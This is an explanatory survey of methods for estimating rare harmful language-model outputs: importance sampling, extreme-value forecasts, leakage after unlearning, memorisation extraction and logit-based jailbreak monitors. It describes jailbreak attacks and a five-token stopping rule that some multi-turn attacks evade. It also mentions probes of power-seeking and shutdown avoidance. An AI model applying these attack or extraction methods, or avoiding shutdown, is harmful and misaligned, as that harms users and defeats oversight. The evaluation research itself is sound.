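Suppose the target's true risk is 0.0001 and 20% of the second model's replies are harmful. Of 500 replies from the second model, about 100 are harmful. If the second model makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true risk. If the evaluator had drawn the 500 replies from the target instead, the chance of seeing no harmful reply would have been 95%.

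To compute each weight, the evaluator runs both models over the same finished reply, which is called forced scoring, then subtracts the second model's summed log-prob from the target's and exponentiates the difference. If a 200-token reply has a log-prob of −157.6 under the target and −150.0 under the second model, the difference is −7.6 and the weight is e⁻⁷·⁶, or 0.0005. The evaluator couldn't get this weight from text alone, because a particular 200-token reply is too unlikely to recur for anyone to estimate its probability by counting. The log-probs must also describe the distribution that users face, including its temperature and any truncation.

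In practice the weights are unequal, which is the main source of error. Suppose 99 of the 100 harmful replies have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.04. The estimate is still about 0.0001, but that one reply contributes four-fifths of it. If a run missed that reply, the estimate would be 0.00002. The ideal second model would be the target restricted to its own harmful replies, since every reply would then have the same weight. Evaluators can't sample from that distribution directly, so they need an approximation.

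### Building the second model

Angell and colleagues made their steered model by changing the target's activations. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations to get a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less. When they removed too much, the steered model wrote harmful replies freely, but in a style the target would rarely use, and the weights became erratic.

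Two adjustments bring the steered model closer to the target. The method can mix the two models' probabilities at each token. It can also let the steered model write only the first few tokens and hand the rest to the target. After the handover, both models give each token the same probability, so the remaining tokens don't affect the weight. Handing over early works well because many refusals depend on how the reply begins. The researchers chose the steering strength, mixture and handover point on a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for all of them.

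Most estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer replies overall, and only 500 for risks of around 0.0001. They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer trait. These savings count only replies, and leave out the work of finding the settings and scoring each reply under both models.

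The comparison could only cover risks large enough to detect in 10,000 replies, and the researchers excluded requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful replies. Even when ten of the 10,000 replies to a request are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful reply rate runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion, and no experiment has checked estimates that small.

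Agreement between the two methods doesn't test the judge either, because both use the same one. A single false alarm can distort the estimate more in importance sampling. In the example above, the 400 harmless replies have an average weight of about 1.25, since the target writes such replies more often than the steered model does. Wrongly flagging one of them adds about 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, this would happen in about 4% of runs, and each of those runs would put the risk at about 26 times its true value. A reviewer should therefore read the flagged replies with the largest weights first.

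Steering requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the ability to write the start of the model's reply and read its logits. They did not test reasoning models. The formula extends to those models if the formula's weight covers the chain of thought as well as the answer, but a weight computed from thousands of tokens is likely to vary much more than one computed from 200.

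### The same request in other words

A precise risk estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk for another. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, paraphrase 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to break the tested models' safety training. Rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

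Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates will exaggerate the effect, so the researchers drew fresh replies to the worst rewordings. The table shows how many of 100 requests produced a harmful reply within 100 attempts:

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A developer who wants to predict what will happen after release therefore needs to know how risk is distributed across prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of prompts have a risk above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does.

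Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the rewordings at random and most requests had versions in both parts. The method also can't predict a risk higher than the highest in its data. If no test prompt has a risk above 0.5, the formula gives a zero chance that any future prompt will, no matter how many there are.

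### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict risks that the test set does not reveal. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It implies that, under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. They assumed one of these, the Gumbel pattern, and checked whether it fitted.

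They needed an elicitation probability for every prompt, including prompts that had produced nothing harmful. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to extract information about it. They chose one short harmful answer per topic and used forced scoring to measure its probability after each prompt. In some experiments they measured only the probability of the key word in that answer, given the words before it. This probability is larger and easier to work with, but it applies to an attack in which the attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply.

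Each probability p then becomes a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher risk. The score can be any number, positive or negative, and always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so forecasts from a straight line through the scores never give an impossible probability.

Let S be the share of prompts that score above a given level. If the Gumbel pattern holds, ln S falls along a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

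ln S = aQ + b

Here Q is the score that a share S of prompts exceed, and a is negative. To find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, set S = 1/n. Then −ln n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The published derivation has a sign slip in its last line and gives ln n − b in place of ln n + b.

As an invented example, suppose that −ln p is 12 for the prompt at the edge of the riskiest 1 in 100, and 9 for the prompt at the edge of the riskiest 1 in 1,000. Their scores are −2.48 and −2.20, which give a = −8.0 and b = −24.5. For 1 prompt in 100,000, ln n is 11.5 and Q is −1.62, so −ln p is about 5.1 and p is about 0.006.

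| Riskiest share of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.0063 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75, where p is the probability that the worst prompt produces the harmful answer. If the worst of 1,000 prompts produced that answer once in 8,000 replies, a developer would forecast that the worst of 100,000 would produce it about once in 160. The formula as printed would instead give a probability of 0.99, but its sign is probably a misprint, because the fitted lines gave sensible forecasts.

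### How good the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, which is a factor of over 1,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends its tail, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

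For safety, the direction of an error matters as well as its size, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. The line through the top ten scores gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The bell curve did worse partly because its fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the extremes.

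Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment, with one reply per prompt:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one harmful reply across many prompts can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.00001 probability of eliciting a harmful reply, that chance is 63%. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts that used a bell curve.

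All of these figures are for one exact wording of an answer, so the true risk may be much greater than the forecast. To test a more realistic measure, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word for the topic. The highest probabilities often lay close to a straight line here too, and forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. However, these probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on this scale. Searching for a key word is also a crude test, since a refusal that mentions the substance would count as a success.

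The same method also worked on choices that might indicate misaligned aims. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The text ended just before the option letter, so the next token was almost certain to be a letter rather than an opening such as "Sure" or "I". In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had pushed the harmful option above 50%, estimates for the worst system prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers caution that these answers may not match what the model does in an open-ended task.

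These forecasts assume that future prompts will be of the same kind as the test prompts, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts will break that assumption. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual prompts can change its slope. The experiments tested forecasts no more than three orders of magnitude ahead, but a developer with 1,000 test prompts would have to forecast six orders ahead to cover a billion.

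Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would rise before the first harmful reply appeared, and refit the line as new prompts came in. This would reduce the problem of changing prompts, though the developer would have to choose in advance which harmful answers to score. Importance sampling could help with that choice, because it covers every wording the judge recognises. Angell and colleagues propose using their estimates in this kind of forecast.

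### A lower bound that can guide a search

Some harmful behaviours depend on circumstances that no test designer would think of, so researchers train other models to look for them. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to write prompts that make a target model show a chosen behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to reward the investigators for prompts that made the desired output more likely. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours, the investigators succeeded every time.

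Rewarding the investigator only for success works poorly when the behaviour is very rare, because nearly every attempt gets no reward. A hopeless prompt then usually gets the same reward as one that makes the behaviour a thousand times more likely. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes a remedy from her research group, Transluce, called the propensity bound. It is a mathematical lower bound on how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour, and it uses replies from a separate model that shows the behaviour more readily.

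The bound starts from the same weights as importance sampling. Take the simplest case, in which every reply from the second model shows the behaviour. The target's elicitation probability is then at least the average weight. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

ln(risk) ≥ average of [ln p(x) − ln q(x)]

If half the replies have a weight of 0.0008 and half have 0.0002, the average weight is 0.0005. Averaging the logarithms of the weights and converting back gives 0.0004, which is a lower bound on that average. If the weights are instead 0.000999 and 0.000001, the average is still 0.0005, but the bound drops to about 0.00003.

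Despite this gap, the bound gives a steadier signal than an ordinary importance-sampling estimate. One reply with a huge weight can dominate that estimate, but the bound uses the logarithm of the weight, which has much less influence. The bound also keeps rising as a prompt improves. If a better prompt raises the log-prob of a harmful reply from −60 to −50, the investigator earns a higher reward even though sampling would still never produce that reply in practice. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the bound this way. It rewards each sampled reply based on a judge's score for how well the reply fits the behaviour and a correction for how likely the target is to write it compared with the second model. The method also includes ordinary replies from the target, which become informative once the investigator has begun to find prompts that work.

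A high lower bound is evidence that the target would show the behaviour, provided that the judge is right and the average covers enough replies. A low one doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because the second model may have written harmful replies of a kind the target is unlikely to produce. A test that finds no harmful replies among n samples is better evidence of rarity, because it puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate.

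Transluce has since used automated search to compile *WeirdChat* (2026), a public catalogue of more than 1,300 behaviour patterns in open-weight models, from inventing a user's name to encouraging self-harm. Such a catalogue shows that a behaviour is possible and under which circumstances, but not how often users create those circumstances. Schwettmann treats that frequency as a separate measurement, which needs real conversations or realistic simulated users.

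### Rare prompts instead of rare replies

The overall rate of harm depends on how common each prompt is and how likely that prompt is to elicit a harmful reply. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) isolated the effect of the prompts by using greedy decoding, so that each prompt has one reply and only the choice of prompt is random. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from their employer, the Alignment Research Center, describes a detector that can tell whether an action proposed by a model would cause large-scale harm. The task is to estimate how often the detector would be triggered, even if no test ever triggers it.

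Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as computer code or Spanish words. The "behaviour" occurred when a particular token was the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to find the behaviour in most cases.

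Two methods used importance sampling on the inputs. They changed the input tokens to raise the target token's logit, then weighted each input that produced the token by how likely that input was originally. The other two tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that produced the token. Quadratic logit decomposition, the more elaborate one, records the activations just before the logits for a set of ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations. The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

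Importance sampling and estimating the risk from a model's activations both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the activation-based approach. Importance sampling succeeds only if it finds an input that triggers the behaviour, which is also the main weakness of searching for jailbreaks. A model might misbehave only when its input contains a password that no search could find, and an activation-based method could in principle still detect that risk.

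The published scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the chosen measure of error can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true values in a real audit. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because the search never found a triggering input. They developed a measure that accepts zeros and an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. For instance, a chance of one in 100 million can be split into eight successive steps that each succeed one time in ten, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate the probability of each step.

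The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised. The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, penalises an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by 1.4. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, so it could beat the staged method under such a measure. When both kinds of error counted equally, the staged method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. Parulekar and Liu conclude that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition, while a team with little time to investigate false alarms may prefer the staged method.

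## Do tests of forgetting and memorisation miss what a model can still say?

Sometimes the unwanted output is a particular piece of information, such as a private address, a page of a copyrighted novel or a fact that would help someone make a biological weapon. Retraining a large model without that data costs too much, so developers use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specified knowledge and leave the rest intact. They draw up a forget set of questions the model should no longer answer and a retain set of questions it should still answer. The usual test asks each forget question once under greedy decoding, and the model passes if the answer doesn't appear.

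A model can pass a test of forgetting while still giving a substantial probability to the answer it was meant to forget. Suppose unlearning cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises that of one wrong answer to 0.35. The greedy reply is now wrong, but about three in ten sampled replies still contain the right answer.

A model can still produce a longer answer it should have forgotten, even when it gives the first token a low probability. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that should have forgotten the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" an average probability of 0.18. Once the sampler had drawn everything up to "£45.5", the final "0" had an average probability of 0.86. These averages come from just two replies that leaked the price, but they illustrate how sampling one unlikely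 token can lead to a part of the answer that the model still gives a high probability.

### Bounds on leakage

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, replaced the single greedy reply with 1,024 sampled ones and calculated an upper bound on the probability that the next reply leaks. When a judge marked each reply as either leaking or not leaking, they used the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. At their 99% confidence level, a question with no leaks in 1,024 replies has a bound of 0.45%, and one with 80 leaks has a bound of about 10%.

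Many leaks are partial, so they also bound the probability that a reply scores above any chosen level x, where the score might be the word overlap with the true answer:

bound(x) = share of replies scoring above x + √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

Here n is the number of replies and α is the accepted chance of error, 0.01 in these experiments. The formula works for any distribution of scores, but the bound it gives is loose. With 1,024 replies, the added term is 4.7 percentage points, so the bound can't fall below that even if no reply leaks.

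They tried the first bound on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. With sampling, the bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions, meaning that roughly 80 or more of the 1,024 replies to each of them contained the keyword.

The method also works for harmful replies. Scholten and colleagues gave three small models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. For the request they examined in detail, the sampled replies were more toxic on average than the greedy reply in all three models. Greedy decoding also underestimated the risk across the full set. Angell and colleagues later found the same with more replies per request.

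### How leakage grows with the number of replies

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the worst of several replies. If S₁ to Sₖ are the leakage scores of k independent replies to a question, then

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, Sₖ)

For a yes/no score this is the probability that at least one of the k replies leaks. To estimate it, they sample 200 replies and average over every possible way of choosing k of them. If c of n replies leak, the estimate is

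1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten leaks in 200 replies, leak@20 is 0.66.

They used two main benchmarks. TOFU asks about invented authors, and the model had to forget 20 of the 200. For this test a second model judged whether each reply implied the true answer. MUSE-News asks about BBC articles, and there the score is the overlap with a short correct answer. The table shows leak@k averaged over the questions, without truncation and at temperature 1:

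| Method | TOFU, k = 1 | TOFU, k = 8 | TOFU, k = 128 | News, k = 1 | News, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | – | – |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| SimNPO | – | – | – | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | – | – |
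| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | – | – |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | – | – |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

GradDiff trains the model to make forget-set answers less likely and retain-set answers more likely. NPO penalises a forget-set answer according to how probable it still is compared with its probability under a reference model. SimNPO and BLUR-NPO are variants of NPO. RULE, the team's own method, repeatedly samples replies from the model, finds those that leak and adds them to the forget set.

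Leakage rises steeply with k for most methods, but much of the rise on TOFU comes from guessing. A model that never saw the forget set scores 0.622 at k = 128, presumably because 128 guesses at an author's genre or birthplace often include the right one. Guessing also affected MUSE-News, where one question asks for the new number of a bus route that used to be 666. The leakiest of 64 replies from a model never trained on the article gave the correct number, 669.

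An unlearned model's score should therefore be compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge, not with zero. By this standard, GradDiff clearly failed on TOFU, and NPO left some knowledge behind. BLUR-NPO scored below the untrained model at every k, so its average gives no evidence of leftover knowledge, although individual questions might. RULE's score of 0.041 is so far below the untrained model's that the training probably taught the model to avoid the right answers, which it may still know.

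Averages over single replies hide most of the difference between greedy decoding and sampling. The NPO model leaked on 19% of the TOFU questions under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its replies leaked under sampling. These figures are close because two changes largely offset each other. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled replies on average, while questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

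Scholten and colleagues proposed the table's entropy penalty to make a model's replies to forget-set questions less varied. It reduced the spread of leakage in their tests, but here it did slightly worse than plain NPO. Making replies more uniform helps only if the reply the model usually gives is harmless.

Sampling settings can also hide leakage. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with k at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it did grow at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. The low top-p had excluded the tokens that begin the forgotten answers, and anyone who runs the same weights without that cut-off can sample those tokens again.

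The metric is a poor fit for multiple-choice questions, because a model that picks one of four letters at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the NPO model stayed at 26% for every number of tries, k, but only because its choice never varied. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-text replies were gibberish. A model unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts internal activations, did leak more as k grew when the researchers judged its free-text replies.

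### Memorised text

To test for a forgotten fact, an evaluator has to recognise the answer however the model words it. Memorised training text is a fixed string, so the evaluator can use forced scoring to get its probability in one pass, without sampling. In the traditional test, the evaluator instead gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, decodes greedily and checks whether the next 50 match exactly.

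A passage with a probability of 0.01 may never appear under greedy decoding, because the reply departs from the passage as soon as another token is more likely. In 100 samples, however, the passage appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, by the same formula as for rare harmful replies.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) builds a measure on this formula. In one of its examples, Pythia 12B, an open research model, ranked every token of a memorised passage first except one, which it ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token at that point, and the output never returned to the passage. Yet the exact passage had a probability of 16.2%, higher than that of the greedy output, so sampling would produce it about once in six attempts.

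They scored 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were part of the models' training data, with sampling restricted to the 40 likeliest tokens:

| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extractable with enough draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The right-hand column has no limit on the number of draws, so it includes passages that almost no user would see. For small numbers of draws, greedy decoding can overstate the risk. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with at least an even chance of appearing reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 draws. By the formula, this means only about 1.3% of the passages had a probability above 4% per draw.

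Greedy tests can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but a lower extraction rate with sampling, at every number of draws. Hayes and colleagues checked that they were measuring memorisation and not luck by scoring emails that were not in Pythia 2.8B's training data. Almost none had at least a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 draws.

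### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and measured the probability of the second half given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token over 50 tokens. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations came close to the threshold.

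Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from the collection, but that average concealed a few books it knew almost completely. The table shows how much of a book falls within passages above each probability:

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
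| Llama 1 65B, same book | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B, same book | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

These are base models. A chat assistant built on one might refuse or paraphrase, so the figures measure what the weights contain, not what its users would see.

### Do leaks that need thousands of draws matter?

A passage that a model generates with a probability of 0.1% takes 1,000 attempts on average to produce. Anyone trying to extract it must already have the preceding 50 tokens, and nothing shows which of the 1,000 outputs is the genuine text. Cooper and colleagues accept that the practical risk from such passages may be limited and point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

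The objection is much weaker for a credit card number. One leak can do serious damage, and Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can often verify such a secret by outside means and discard the wrong guesses. They decline to set a general threshold and suggest asking how many queries an adversary could make, which a provider can limit.

Ordinary users' queries also add to the risk of a leak. To keep the chance of leaking a password below 1% over a million queries, the chance per query must be below about one in 100 million. Confirming that by sampling would take around 300 million replies, none containing the password, whereas forced scoring gives the probability of the exact password directly.

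The expected number of draws can also overstate how hard it is to extract text for someone who controls the decoding. Beam search keeps several likely continuations in parallel and returns the most probable one it finds. Cooper and colleagues used it to generate a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. They supplied only the starting text "Mr. and Mrs. D" and chapter headings where the model tried to stop.

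### When one wording has a low probability

Forced scoring can also miss knowledge, because it measures the probability of one exact string. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B reproduced a passage exactly with probability 0.143 and produced two slightly different versions with probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, for a total of 0.358. In other cases, the exact text had a probability of zero while the near-copies totalled more than 0.85. When sampling is restricted to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the exact text has zero probability if even one of its tokens falls outside that set.

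Scoring every near-copy is impossible, since more than a trillion 50-token texts differ from a given one in at most two places. Sampling takes about 100,000 replies per passage to reliably estimate a combined probability of 0.1%. The researchers instead used beam search to collect likely continuations and added up the probabilities of those within a few token edits of the original. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the combined probability and takes about as much compute as sampling 20 replies. The method raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

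An unlearned model may assign a tiny probability to the reference answer and its near-copies, yet still state the fact in a different sentence. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore judged sampled replies by meaning. In one of their WMDP examples, the model chose the wrong multiple-choice option but revealed hazardous information in a free-form answer.

A passage that has a low probability after one prompt may also have a higher probability after another. With 50-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B seemed to have memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800-token prompts the figure was nearly 80%.

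## Can token probabilities flag harm while a reply is being written?

Evaluators can sample thousands of replies or score whole books before a model's release. Once the model is in use, a monitor has to judge one request or one reply at a time. If it detects harm within the first few words of a reply, the system can stop the reply before the user has read it. Many operators use a guard model for this, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

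Token probabilities can help in two ways. A monitor can use the monitored model's own probabilities, as the logit monitor for evaluation awareness does, and check them for signs that the model nearly refused. It can also run a guard model on the reply and use the probability the guard assigns to the word "unsafe", without waiting for the guard to generate a verdict. This second method works even if the monitored model returns only text, because operators can run the guard on their own machines.

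### Signs of refusal in the first token

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. A model that falls for one may begin its reply with "Sure" and still give "Sorry" a much higher probability than it would after an ordinary question. MULI, a detector presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, uses the logits of the first reply token to exploit such differences. It feeds them into a logistic regression, which adds up the logits with learned weights:

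ln(odds that the prompt is harmful) = b + Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The regression is sparse, meaning that training pushes most weights to zero and leaves a small set of informative tokens. For example, suppose "Sorry" has a weight of 0.8, "Sure" has −0.5 and b is −1. After a harmless question, the logits are 6 for "Sorry" and 10 for "Sure", which gives log-odds of −1.2 and a probability of harm of 0.23. After a disguised harmful request, the logit of "Sorry" is 9 and that of "Sure" is still 10. The log-odds are then 1.2 and the probability of harm is 0.77, although "Sure" is still the more likely first word.

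The model computes these logits anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar detector that uses the output probabilities of the first few tokens, also in one pass. Both methods classify the prompt. To detect whether a model refuses after a bad start, a monitor has to track the probabilities as the reply continues.

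### Compliance against refusal, token by token

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, do this with a method they call Temporal Logit Observability. They wrote a list of 21 words and phrases typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and a list of 26 typical of refusal or warning, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". At each position t, the method averages the ten highest logits from each list and takes the difference:

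Sₜ = average compliance logit − average refusal logit

A margin of 3 means that a typical compliance token is about 20 times as likely as a typical refusal token, since e³ is about 20. The margin before the first token, S₀, reflects the effect of the prompt alone. The crossing time is the first token of the reply at which the margin drops below zero, meaning that a typical refusal token is now more likely than a typical compliance token. The method needs the logits of these specific compliance and refusal tokens, which a list of the 20 most likely tokens seldom contains.

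The team tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They used three types of attack: one spread over several turns, one that adds an optimised suffix and one that wraps the request in a template. They used 60 harmful prompts for each of the twelve combinations of model and attack, for 720 replies in total. They used Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to classify which attacks had succeeded.

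Failed attacks usually crossed into refusal early. The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.771, and the crossing time did so with an AUROC of 0.784. The labels contain errors, however. Two of the researchers read 240 replies, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed, and found 132 clear-cut. Llama Guard's label matched theirs on 102 of those.

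Raw margins are hard to compare between models. Before the first token, harmful prompts gave averages of about 7 to 12 on Qwen and 0.6 to 4.4 on Llama. Park and colleagues therefore calibrate them against harmless prompts in the same attack format:

relative position = (successful attacks − all harmful prompts) / (harmless prompts − all harmful prompts)

Each term is an average margin. The relative position is 0 if successful attacks have the same average margin as harmful prompts in general, and 1 if they have the same average margin as harmless prompts. With the template attack on Llama, the average margin during the reply was −0.11 for all harmful prompts and 0.72 for harmless prompts. The relative position was 0.84, so the average margin for successful attacks must have been about 0.59.

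This calibration can distinguish attacks that succeed about equally often. The template attack on Llama succeeded 55.0% of the time and the suffix attack on Mistral 56.7%, but their relative positions during the reply were 0.84 and −0.17. The measure becomes less informative as attacks succeed more often, because the successes are part of the harmful average. At a success rate of 80%, only a fifth of the difference between successful and failed attacks remains in the numerator. The measure can be used to study groups of attacks, but a monitor can't compute it for a single reply whose outcome is unknown.

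### Stopping a reply after five tokens

For live use, the researchers tried a simpler rule. If the margin hasn't fallen below zero within five tokens, the system stops the reply and substitutes a refusal. Across all twelve combinations, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.6% to 13.1%. The table shows the share before and after:

| Model | Multi-turn attack | Suffix attack | Template attack |
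|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.0% → 5.0% | 8.3% → 1.7% | 55.0% → 8.3% |
| Mistral | 5.0% → 5.0% | 56.7% → 53.3% | 80.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen | 40.0% → 40.0% | 76.7% → 8.3% | 58.3% → 5.0% |
| Gemma | 18.3% → 18.3% | 33.3% → 11.7% | 38.3% → 0.0% |

The rule stopped none of the successful multi-turn attacks. In each, the margin must have fallen below zero within five tokens, and the model then complied anyway. The rule cut the success rate of the suffix attack on Qwen by 68 points, but the crossing time hardly distinguished successful from failed attacks (AUROC 0.519), so the rule must have stopped most replies of both kinds.

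Plain harmless questions produced no false alarms. This is a little surprising, since there is no reason for a helpful answer to a harmless question to turn towards refusal. The margin probably drops for other reasons too. For harmless prompts with an optimised suffix, the margin averaged below zero during the reply in three of the four models.

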